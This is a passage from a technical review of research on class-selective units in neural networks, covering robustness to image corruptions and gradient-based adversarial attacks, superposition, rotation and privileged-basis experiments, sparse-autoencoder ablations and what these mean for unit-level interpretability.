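A later paper, *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024), bears on the idea that selective units are leftovers. It tracked single units in small ReLU networks from their random starting weights to the end of training. When the inputs contained no noise, units that began with a strong enough preference for some members of a class over others kept it. When the inputs were noisy, such units could come to distinguish mainly between classes instead. A unit's preferences can therefore be left over from its starting weights or produced by training, depending on the setting. However, the leftover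 preferences in this study date from before training, not from its first epoch.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) suggest a different reason why selective units exist. They studied "Rosetta Neurons", which have similar activation patterns in independently trained networks. Their vision models had up to 5 billion parameters and their language models up to 30 billion. Larger models had more Rosetta Neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all neurons. Rosetta Neurons were also more selective in larger models, while the growing population of other neurons remained less selective.

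Dravid and colleagues' mathematical model explains selectivity as a trade-off between a feature's usefulness and the limited number of neurons available to represent it. If that is right, some selective neurons remain in a trained network because their features are useful enough to justify using a neuron. However, the study compared models of different sizes and did not follow selectivity through training, so this explanation could be true of some units while others are left over from earlier in training.

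## Does selectivity make a network more or less robust to altered images?

Leavitt and Morcos also tested networks trained with their selectivity regularizer on altered images, in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020). Networks with lower selectivity were more robust to ordinary damage such as blur, but less robust to small changes computed to make them fail.

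Natural corruption, such as camera noise, blur, fog, snow or heavy compression, doesn't depend on which network is classifying the image. In an adversarial attack, the attacker uses the network's weights to calculate which tiny adjustment to each pixel will increase the network's error the most. People often can't see these changes.

### Blur, noise and weather

Leavitt and Morcos tested robustness to natural corruptions using altered versions of the Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, with 15 and 19 types of corruption respectively. Training ResNet18 to be less selective (α = −2) raised its accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types. Reducing selectivity also improved ResNet50 on 14 of the 15 types and ResNet20 on 14 of the 19 CIFAR-10 types. Raising selectivity generally made networks more vulnerable to corruption.

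The ResNet20 result is the weakest. If results on each corruption type were equally likely to improve or worsen, 14 or more improvements out of 19 would occur about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that 3% implies, because several of the types are kinds of noise or blur, and results on them tend to rise and fall together.

Mild suppression also improved ResNet18's accuracy on unaltered images, which could explain some of the gain on corrupted images but can't easily explain all of it. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by at most about 2 points, from 51.6% to 53.6%, so the regularized network kept at least 31% of its accuracy on corrupted images, compared with about 26% for the ordinary network. Leavitt and Morcos also controlled for accuracy on unaltered images in their corruption tests.

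They also tested whether training a network to be more robust changes its selectivity. AugMix is a training method that blends each image with randomly altered copies of itself, which makes networks more robust to corruption. Networks trained with AugMix had lower class selectivity, although the method does not explicitly target selectivity. AugMix also changes much else about a network, so this is supporting evidence at most.

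It is less clear that class selectivity itself causes the difference in robustness. The regularizer also partly penalizes variation unrelated to class, and training a unit to respond evenly to all images might make its response change less when an image is blurred.

### Changes computed to cause errors

The simplest attack in the study is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It calculates how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly, then moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. To a first approximation, the loss becomes

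$$L(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L)\approx L(x)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$$

where the last term adds up the absolute sensitivities of all the pixel values.

An invented example shows why the attack works so well. A Tiny ImageNet picture contains 12,288 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them changes the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by 0.05 times as much, and the attacker changes each number by 1/255, a single step of brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change lowers the lead, it falls by about 2.4. If the changes have random signs, as in noise, they mostly cancel, and the lead typically moves by about 0.02. A network can therefore be quite insensitive to noise and still fail under attack.

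Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this in smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_t)\right)$$

Here η is the step size, and Π clips each pixel value to within ε of the original.

Networks with higher selectivity were more robust to both attacks than networks with lower selectivity, the reverse of the corruption result. (One sentence in the paper's results section gives the opposite ordering, but the abstract and captions give the ordering reported here.) Leavitt and Morcos plot the accuracies but don't list the numbers, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

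### How strong was the attack?

PGD had a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 0.0001, so it would need about 627 steps to move a pixel value from the original to the limit. The only step count the paper gives for attacks on test images is 40, in its analysis of dimensionality. Forty steps can move a value by at most 0.004, or about 1/255, from the starting image. In that analysis, at least, the stated budget is a poor measure of the attack's real strength.

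Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the strength of the attack. For example, a network might have small gradients close to the test images and much larger ones slightly further away, so it would look robust to a weak attack but fail under a stronger one.

Gradients can also mislead an attacker, a problem called gradient masking. A ReLU unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back, so the gradient doesn't show that a larger change to the image would switch the unit on. Training that strongly encourages selectivity may worsen this problem by leaving more units outputting zero. Leavitt and Morcos checked for masking with a transfer test, which uses adversarial images computed on one network to attack another. The test is sensible, but a network can resist images computed on another network and still be vulnerable to a better attack computed on itself. They report no attack stronger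 than FGSM and PGD. The result would be much more convincing with many more attack steps, several random starting points and a method that doesn't need gradients.

Differences in clean accuracy could also affect the attack results, because the control for them covers only the corruption tests. This is a minor concern for the low-selectivity networks. Mildly suppressing selectivity slightly improved ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, so lower clean accuracy can't explain why it did worse under attack.

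Raising selectivity, however, made networks less accurate on clean images, and a network can become more robust by learning less. For example, no attack can change the output of a network that always gives the same answer, but that network classifies only one in 200 Tiny ImageNet images correctly. Comparing high-selectivity networks with ordinary networks whose training was stopped early, at the same clean accuracy, would help show whether selectivity itself adds robustness.

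### Gradients and dimensions

Leavitt and Morcos propose an explanation based on two measurements. One is how much the gradient of each unit's activation with respect to the input varies between images and between units. This gradient measures how strongly a unit reacts to small changes in the pixels. It varied less in low-selectivity networks. They suggest that this uniformity lets an attacker exploit more of the units for any given image.

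The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures this kind of variability. For example, a unit with sensitivities of 2, 2, 2 and 2 to four images has a coefficient of 0, while a unit with sensitivities of 8, 0, 0 and 0 has the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.7.

If changing the network's answer requires a sensitivity of at least 1, the attacker succeeds on all four images through the uniform unit but on only one through the variable unit. If it requires a sensitivity of 3, as it might with a weaker attack, the attacker fails on every image through the uniform unit but still succeeds on one through the variable unit. Uniform gradients are therefore a weakness only against sufficiently strong attacks, which is another reason to test a wide range of attack strengths.

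The other measurement is dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much variance each accounts for, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The dimensionality of a layer with *N* units is

$$\frac{1}{N}\min\left\{k:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i}\ge 0.95\right\}$$

If 16 directions account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 64 units, the layer's dimensionality is 16/64, or 0.25. The researchers measured the dimensionality of an alteration's effect in the same way, using the difference between the layer's responses to the altered and clean images.

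Early-layer activity had more dimensions when selectivity was lower. Adversarial images also increased this dimensionality more than corrupted images did. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that low selectivity gives an attacker more to exploit.

Extra dimensions might help a network withstand corruption but make it more vulnerable to attack, and there is a plausible geometric reason. Suppose that only one direction in a layer leads to a wrong answer. A random disturbance spread evenly over 25 directions has a component in the harmful direction of about a fifth of its length. Over 100 directions, that falls to a tenth. An attacker who can choose the direction can put the whole disturbance into the harmful one in either case, and extra dimensions may also add harmful directions to choose from.

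This remains a correlation. The regularizer changed selectivity, dimensionality and gradients together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them affected robustness. The 95% cut-off also leaves out directions with little natural variance, which an attacker may be able to use.

### Interference between features

More recent work relates adversarial robustness to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap. Less superposition would let more units each represent a single feature. This is related to class selectivity but differs from it, because several classes can share a feature.

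When features overlap, an attacker can change one substantially by making small changes to many others. For example, if 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2, raising each of them by a barely noticeable 0.1 changes the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.0. Ordinary images rarely activate so many overlapping features at once, but an attacker can alter an image so that it does.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested how superposition affects vulnerability to adversarial examples in small models that had to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units. They varied superposition by changing how rare the features were, since a model can pack rare features together with less error. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for one dip where features formed opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples also reduced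 superposition.

Gorton and Lewis then compared ImageNet networks trained against attacks of different sizes. Nobody can measure superposition directly in these networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activity and used the reconstruction error as a substitute. With the same number of active features, the error was lower for the more robust networks. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But activity concentrated in a few directions would also be easier to reconstruct, and that would fit the dimensionality account just as well.

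They also counted how many autoencoder features an average image activated before and after an attack.

| Layer | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

(Gorton and Lewis call the network a ResNet18, but the layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.)

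These results broadly support the adversarial half of Leavitt and Morcos, in that less entangled networks were more robust. They match less well on location, since PGD increased the number of active features most in the last stage, by a factor of 2.8, whereas Leavitt and Morcos emphasize the early layers. But the number of active features per image and dimensionality are different measures. An attack that activated the same 200 extra features in every image would sharply raise the count per image but might hardly change dimensionality, while one that activated five different extra features in each image could raise dimensionality a lot and the count very little.

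*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports similar vulnerabilities in toy models and vision transformers, but claims only that superposition is sufficient for them, not that it is necessary. A smaller study, *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), compared active pathways in networks for two-class tasks. After adversarial training, attacked images shared fewer pathways with images of the other class, which looks like greater selectivity. But images of the same class also shared fewer pathways, so the change isn't simply a move towards one reliable detector per class.

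The best counter-evidence comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They measured each autoencoder feature's share *p* of the total activation, and calculated the effective number of features as

$$F=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right)$$

Four features with equal shares give *F* = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing *F* by the number of units gives the degree of superposition.

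If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this ratio, but in some of Bereska and colleagues' networks it rose even though robustness improved. Adversarial training added features when the task was easy and the network had plenty of units, and removed them when the task was hard or units were few. This pattern held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, on datasets no harder than CIFAR-10. Whether selective units come with adversarial robustness may depend on capacity in the same way, but two or three ResNets are too few to tell.

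### Monosemantic features and noisy images

*Beyond Interpretability* directly challenges the corruption result. It tested monosemantic features on altered images as well as on wrong labels. One set of features came from a training method that forbids negative feature values. Almost all the images that activate a given feature in this set belong to one class, so these features are close to class-selective units. A classifier trained on clean images with these features did better than one with ordinary features when the test images contained noise or came from a different source, and its advantage grew with the amount of noise. Features from a sparse autoencoder also helped.

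Selectivity appears to help against noise in *Beyond Interpretability* and to hurt in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, but the two studies changed different parts of the network. *Beyond Interpretability* compared the final features, just before the classifier, while Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity regularizer acted on every hidden layer. A network might well be most robust with general-purpose units in its early layers and class-specific units at the end. The sparse features also set small values to zero, which may remove much of the noise regardless of what the features mean.

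The paper's mathematical argument is less persuasive than its experiments. The paper scores a monosemantic feature, *x*₁, and a polysemantic one, *x*₁ − *x*₂, by dividing the distance between two class means by the product of the two standard deviations. Halving every value of a feature doubles this score without making the classes any easier to separate. The claim that the monosemantic feature becomes better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, although the claim that the monosemantic feature's score falls by a smaller proportion does not.

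*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses sparse features to fine-tune models that match images with text.

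## Are single units better places to look than other directions?

Each layer of a network passes on weighted sums of its units' outputs, so the network may use information that lies along directions combining several units. A unit with low class selectivity can be part of a highly selective direction, which scoring units one at a time would miss.

### Two unselective units that identify both classes

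Suppose there are two classes. Let *a* be 1 for images of the first class and 0 for images of the second, and let *b* be the reverse. Unit 1 outputs *a* + *b*, and unit 2 outputs *a* + 2*b*.

| Direction | Response to first class | Response to second class | Selectivity index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Unit 2 minus unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice unit 1 minus unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

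Neither unit looks like a class detector, but subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 isolates *b*, and subtracting unit 2 from twice unit 1 isolates *a*. If the network uses these two differences as its class scores, it classifies every image correctly, and removing either unit reduces its accuracy to chance.

A more selective direction doesn't always separate classes better. If each unit's output varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between the units has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The class averages are 1 apart both for unit 2 alone and for the difference, so unit 2 alone separates the classes more reliably. The difference has a higher selectivity index only because the subtraction removes a background response.

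### Do random directions look as meaningful as units?

Five years before the ablation dispute, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents. They collected the held-out images that activated a single unit most strongly, then did the same for random directions, which are random weighted sums of a layer's units. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, both methods produced sets of digits with similar strokes. In AlexNet, both produced coherent sets of photographs.

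However, Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at the ones with the highest activations. Suppose a layer places the images of each digit in a separate cluster. The images furthest along almost any direction will then come from one or two clusters, so they will look alike even if the direction means little for the other images. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not explain the network's behaviour on the rest of its inputs.

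Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a unit's top images can be misleading. Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" gets a perfect score if only the three images that activate the unit count, since all three show animals. But the label's intersection over union (IoU) is only 0.5, because the unit doesn't respond to the other three animals. The label "pet" scores 1 on both measures. Of the 18 measures they tested, IoU was one of only five that reliably penalized labels that were too broad or too narrow.

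### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues used IoU to compare units with random directions in their 2017 paper *Network Dissection*. They took the 256 units of the fifth convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on scenes, rotated these axes at random, and labelled the 256 new directions the same way as the units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. If most directions were interpretable, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

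The rotation destroys no information, since later layers can reverse it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, checked this by retraining AlexNet's fully connected layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with rotated input and to 51.9% with unrotated input. The researchers also repeated the rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and interpretability fell in both.

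The longer paper also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best unit's.

The test compares units only with random mixtures. In a random direction through 256 units, each unit has a typical weight of about 1/16, so a good detector contributes little and the other 255 units add their own responses. Units can be much better than these mixtures and still be worse than a well-chosen combination. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units hurts the worst-hit class more than removing random directions does, but this also compares units only with random mixtures.

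### Choosing the combination

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for well-chosen combinations. Using the concept labels in Broden, they learned a weight for every filter in a layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. To predict whether an image contained a concept, they calculated

$$f(x)=\sigma\left(b+\sum_k w_k\,\bar{A}_k(x)\right)$$

where *Ā* is a filter's average activation over the image, *w* its weight, *b* a bias, and σ the sigmoid function, which turns the sum into a probability. They also learned weights for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels show the concept. They then compared each combination with the best single filter on images they had not used for learning the weights. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well.

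| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a combination can match any single filter by giving the others a weight of zero. It should do worse only when the learning goes wrong. Most of the failures involved concepts with very few examples. In layer 5, 103 of the 133 classification failures were for concepts with at most 20 positive training images.

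The size of the gain is better evidence. Combining filters improved performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by five to six in networks trained without them. These gains are presumably in segmentation, since accuracy on a balanced two-way test can't rise that much. Classification scores for most kinds of concept stopped improving with about 50 of the layer's 256 filters, and scores for scenes with about 15.

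Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share filters. One filter in layer 5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helps the network recognize all three without being selective for any one of them.

Single filters were still informative. From the third layer on, for about 80% of the concepts, filters that performed better on their own tended to receive larger positive weights in the combination. These results are therefore compatible with the rotation test. Units are much better places to look than random directions, but a combination fitted to a concept usually captures it better than any single unit.

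A fitted combination shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses the information in that way. The segmentation combinations are also not strictly directions, because Fong and Vedaldi converted each filter's response to on or off before adding the responses.

### Why a ReLU can favour single units

If nothing non-linear happened between two layers, their units would have no special status. Let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the weights of the two layers. For any rotation *Q*,

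$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{T})(QW_1)x$$

so the network could rotate all its units, adjust the next layer's weights and give the same answers. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Rotating before the ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating after it.

Suppose an image contains two features with non-negative strengths *a* and *b*. If each feature has its own unit, the ReLU leaves both values unchanged. If the network instead rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the units receive (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. An image with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 gives 1.41 and −1.41, which the ReLU turns into 1.41 and 0. An image with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 also gives 1.41 and 0. The next layer can't distinguish the two images, although it could with one unit per feature.

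A network can avoid this loss by adding a bias large enough to keep the second unit positive, but the unit then behaves linearly and the ReLU adds nothing. The ReLU therefore makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) found that activations tend to align with "privileged" axes created by the activation function. These axes are not always the units, which supports the idea that the activation function causes the alignment.

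*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that retraining could not undo a random rotation in a convolutional network that had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that accuracy fell significantly. This seems to conflict with the successful retraining of AlexNet, but the position of the rotation may explain the difference. The rotation in AlexNet was just before a fully connected layer, whose weights can absorb it exactly. If a ReLU follows the rotation, it discards part of the result, and later weights generally can't reverse the rotation.

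### Do different networks learn the same axes?

If units are special, networks trained separately might be expected to develop similar ones. Common similarity measures, including the CCA and CKA used in the selectivity experiments, can't test this because rotating a layer doesn't change their scores. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, therefore match individual units. For two layers with *N* units each, their correlation score is

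$$s=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_{\pi(i)})$$

where π pairs each unit *x* in one network with a unit *y* in the other, and the score uses the best possible pairing. If the layers differ in size, a unit can divide its match among several partners. Khosla and Williams report that the tuning of single units in deep layers is similar across networks to a greater degree than chance would produce.

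In a 2025 conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extend this to networks with different architectures and training objectives, and to comparisons between networks and brains. They also report that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

By contrast, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* found that, at all but the narrowest widths, units matched less well between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. Untrained networks may be a demanding comparison, though, because many of their units could match by responding to the same simple properties, such as brightness.

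Two networks can each have special axes without having the same ones. One network might have separate units for dogs and cats, and the other might have separate units for ears and tails. Rotating the units before a ReLU could damage either network.

In another conference abstract, *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared axes help performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding each for either matching or avoiding the units in one layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks that matched the reference were more accurate, and the difference was larger for deeper layers.

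This is suggestive, but their matching score also depends on what information the layer contains. A network trained to differ from a good one may lose useful features instead of just rotating them. A better test would vary how well the units match while holding a rotation-invariant measure such as CKA constant. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026) continues the debate by studying how features develop during training.

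### More features than units

Superposition can produce unselective units even if every feature is specific to one class. Fong and Vedaldi give a reason to expect superposition, which is that a layer usually has far fewer filters than a complex scene has concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that networks can use their non-linearities to handle interference between overlapping features.

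Suppose a layer has four units and must represent six classes. There are six ways to choose two units out of four, so each class can switch on a different pair. To detect the class that uses units 1 and 2, the next layer adds those two outputs, subtracts the outputs of units 3 and 4, and applies a ReLU. The result is 2 for that class and 0 for the other five. This detector works as long as each image contains only one class. If an image contains both that class and the class that uses units 3 and 4, all four units switch on and the detector outputs 0.

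Each unit in this layer is polysemantic, because it responds to three classes that may be unrelated. Its selectivity index is 0.43, but the next layer can build a detector with an index of 1 for every class. Leavitt and Morcos searched for selectivity that had shifted from single units to other directions, but their search could miss some of these detectors. It allowed only directions at right angles to each other, and a layer can't have more of those than it has units.

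Single units can be just as mixed as other directions. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that units in the hidden fully connected layers of an image classifier tend to respond to several different concepts. An image generated to activate one of these units combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

Superposition doesn't always lower the class selectivity index much, however. If a unit responds equally to *k* of *N* classes and not at all to the rest, its index is

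$$\frac{N-k}{N+k-2}$$

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a unit that responds to four unrelated classes still has an index of 0.99. The index falls to 0.67 only if the unit responds to 200 classes, and to 0.25 only if it responds to 600. The middle layers of the ResNet-50 in the early-training experiments had average indices between 0.2 and 0.4, so their units can't simply be detectors for a handful of classes each. Features that many classes share, or a steady background response, seem more likely to explain such low indices.

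A mixed unit also does not prove that the layer has too few units. In the opening example, two units mix two classes even though each class could have its own unit. Bau and colleagues (2020) also found that several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", matched more than one unit in the same layer. This is a little surprising if units are scarce, although these units may respond to different kinds of airplane or head.

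### Removing a learned direction

Sparse autoencoders are used to find directions that are easier to interpret than units, without a predefined list of concepts. But a selective direction may affect the network's answer as little as a selective unit does. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested this in a ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, that classified aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy.

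Sharma trained an autoencoder to re-express the 768 channels of the last feature stage as 8,192 sparse features, and picked eight that seemed interpretable. Three were highly selective, in that each one's 50 most activating image patches all came from a single aircraft family. For each feature, Sharma took the images containing its top 50 patches, set the feature to zero everywhere in the feature map, and passed the reconstructed activity to the classifier. The correct class's pre-softmax score fell by only 0.098 on average, and the predicted class never changed.

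Blurring the part of the image around each feature's top patch had a much larger effect. The score fell by 4.5 and the prediction changed in 22% of cases. When Sharma blurred a random region of the same size, the score fell by 1.1 and the prediction changed in 4.5% of cases. The features therefore marked parts of the image that mattered, but the network didn't depend on any single feature.

Redundancy could hide a feature's importance here, as it can in single-unit ablation. The autoencoder has more than ten times as many features as there are channels, so it may have split what the network treats as one aircraft part among several features. Sharma suggests removing groups of related features, which would test this directly.

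## What do the results imply for interpreting a network unit by unit?

People who explain an image classifier through its units usually begin with the ones easiest to describe, such as one that responds to beds. Morcos and colleagues warned in 2018 that this could mislead, because removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing units with no clear preference. Two years later, Leavitt and Morcos found that networks could classify about as well when their units were much less selective. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they suggested that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for anyone trying to understand how a network works.

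This argument works best as a warning about biased samples. Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which 20 are easy to describe. If a unit's importance is unrelated to how easy it is to describe, those 20 will account for about a fifth of the total damage from removing units one at a time. Even a perfect description of them would leave about four fifths of the damage unexplained.

The results do not give a strong reason to ignore selective units, since a unit can be important without being more important than the others. Kanda and colleagues found that deleting a selective unit could slightly improve performance, but they wrote that this does not make such units useless.

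### What overall accuracy can't distinguish

Zhou and colleagues question the test in their reply, because averaging accuracy over hundreds of classes will make any specialized part of a network seem dispensable, even if one class depends on it heavily.

They also argue that knowing what a unit responds to helps predict which classes the network will recognize less well without it. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for instance, removing a unit that responds to wheels did the most harm to the recognition of three classes in which wheels are an important part. Someone who knew only what the unit responds to could have guessed the kind of class affected, though probably not the exact three.

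Later in 2018, Barrett and colleagues, a team that included Morcos, disputed Zhou and colleagues' description of the relationship between a unit's selectivity and the damage to its worst-hit class as particularly strong. They put the correlation at about −0.22 (negative because damage is recorded as a negative number) and called it relatively weak. It would account for only about 5% of the variation in damage. They reported that some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

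The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that some selective units matter a great deal for recognizing particular classes, and neither has shown that selectivity alone is a reliable way to find them. Describing a unit as a "bed unit" is a good reason to test how removing it affects the network's recognition of bedrooms, but the description doesn't establish that effect without the test.

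### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from running three claims together. Someone who calls a unit a bed detector may mean any of them.

| Claim | How to test it | Experiments of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| People can describe what the unit responds to | Compare the description with the unit's responses to many images, including weak responses | Network Dissection, hit rates and false-alarm rates |
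| The unit affects the network's output | Remove or change the unit in the trained network | Ablation, with accuracy measured for each class |
| The network needed such a unit to learn | Train a network in a way that prevents such units from forming | The selectivity regularizer |

None of these claims implies the others. A unit that responds to every bed and nothing else has no effect if the next layer gives it a weight of zero. A network can also depend on two units that each look unselective and identify the class only in combination.

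A trained network may depend on a unit that it could have learned to do without. Suppose one network has a single bed unit, and a second network, trained to have low selectivity, spreads the same information over 30 units. Removing the bed unit from the first network will damage its recognition of bedrooms, even though the second network recognizes bedrooms without such a unit.

The results from the selectivity regularizer provide little evidence about whether studying selective units helps to explain a particular trained network. That explanation depends on what the network learned and now uses, and the results only concern what networks need to learn.

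This distinction also affects a common criticism of ablation. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit in place. This is a serious problem for testing whether networks need selective units to learn. It matters much less for finding out what the existing network relies on, because that network did develop with the unit, and redundancy is the bigger difficulty in that case.

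### Turning a description into a hypothesis

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers trust intuitive pictures of units too readily. They give an example, which they credit to Huszár, of a unit that responds to images of random noise, like television static. A program that searches for the image that most activates this unit may produce a plain grey square instead.

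This could happen if the unit's activation reflects how probable an image is when every pixel value varies independently around grey, following a bell curve. The most probable image is uniformly grey, because every value is at the centre of the curve. Actual noise images are far from it. For an image made of 12,288 numbers, their typical distance from the grey square is about √12,288, or 111, times the standard deviation of one number. The grey square activates the unit most, but it gives a very poor idea of the images that normally activate it.

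Leavitt and Morcos name three assumptions that such pictures encourage:

- The picture represents how the unit behaves in general.
- The unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's task.
- The unit's behaviour is representative of the whole network.

Nothing in the table supports the last assumption. Even if we fully understood one bed unit, including how it affects the classification of bedrooms, that would not show that the rest of the layer works the same way.

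They compare these pictures with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. Many of the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Edges also attract people's attention, so the maps looked sensible even when they contained almost no information about the network.

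Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They develop one in four steps:

1. Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. This is too vague to test.
2. If feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective neurons. This is testable, but finding such neurons wouldn't show that they do anything.
3. If feature selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing feature-selective neurons should lower accuracy.
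4. Removing neurons selective for a particular feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on images that contain it, such as round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve-selective direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

A hypothesis of the last kind about the bed unit might combine two predictions, either of which could turn out to be false: removing the unit will lower accuracy on new images of bedrooms by at least 10 points, and it will affect accuracy on streets no more than removing a random unit does.

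The proposal is sensible, though Zhou and colleagues had already done something similar in 2018. They related selectivity to the damage in specific classes and used random directions as a comparison. Leavitt and Morcos do not discuss that result in their review of the ablation evidence.

Their strongest hypothesis also has two weaknesses. It uses ablation to test whether selectivity is "necessary", although the same paper explains that ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn selective units. Redundancy could also make its prediction fail even if the network relies on detecting curves. Predictions about groups of similar neurons would be safer.

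Leavitt and Morcos cite as a good example the work of Bau and colleagues (2019) on networks that generate images. Bau and colleagues controlled whether windows or people appeared in the images by changing the activity of certain sets of units. Unlike measuring a correlation between the units and windows, this tests the units' effects directly.

### A preference for a feature is not a preference for a class

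All the main experiments on whether networks need selective units measured class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues noted that a class can count as a very abstract feature, so their results might extend to feature selectivity, but they didn't test this.

In a 2018 experiment by Ukita, removing orientation-selective units did more harm than removing less selective ones, which suggests that the results don't extend to simple visual features. Leavitt and Morcos report that orientation selectivity was also correlated with how well the networks generalized, and they accept that the study shows some types of selectivity are important.

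A hypothetical example shows how Ukita's result fits with the 2018 ablations. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to a vertical edge and 0 to a horizontal one. Its orientation index, the difference between the two responses divided by their sum, is 1. Now suppose that 55% of the edges in pictures of one class are vertical, compared with an average of 50% in the other classes. The unit's mean response is then 5.5 for that class and 5 for the others, so its class selectivity index is 0.5/10.5, or about 0.05.

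In the 2018 ablations, this unit would have counted as unselective. If removing it had done a lot of damage, that would have been evidence against the importance of selectivity, even though the unit has a clear preference that is easy to describe.

Units that several classes share may be especially useful for unfamiliar images. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper et al., 2025) examines how networks recognize objects in orientations missing from training. Training on a larger number of familiar objects helped, but only for two-dimensional rotations of familiar orientations. The paper proposes that neurons tuned to features common to familiar and unfamiliar objects make this generalization possible, and it presents some supporting data. The class selectivity index would tend to undervalue such neurons, because a neuron that responds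 equally to a feature of two objects can't be selective for just one of them.

The case against class-selective units therefore doesn't rule out interpreting units in general. Even the bed unit in Places responds to an object found in several kinds of scene, and describing it that way makes its effects on bedrooms and youth hostels easier to understand.

### The sentiment neuron

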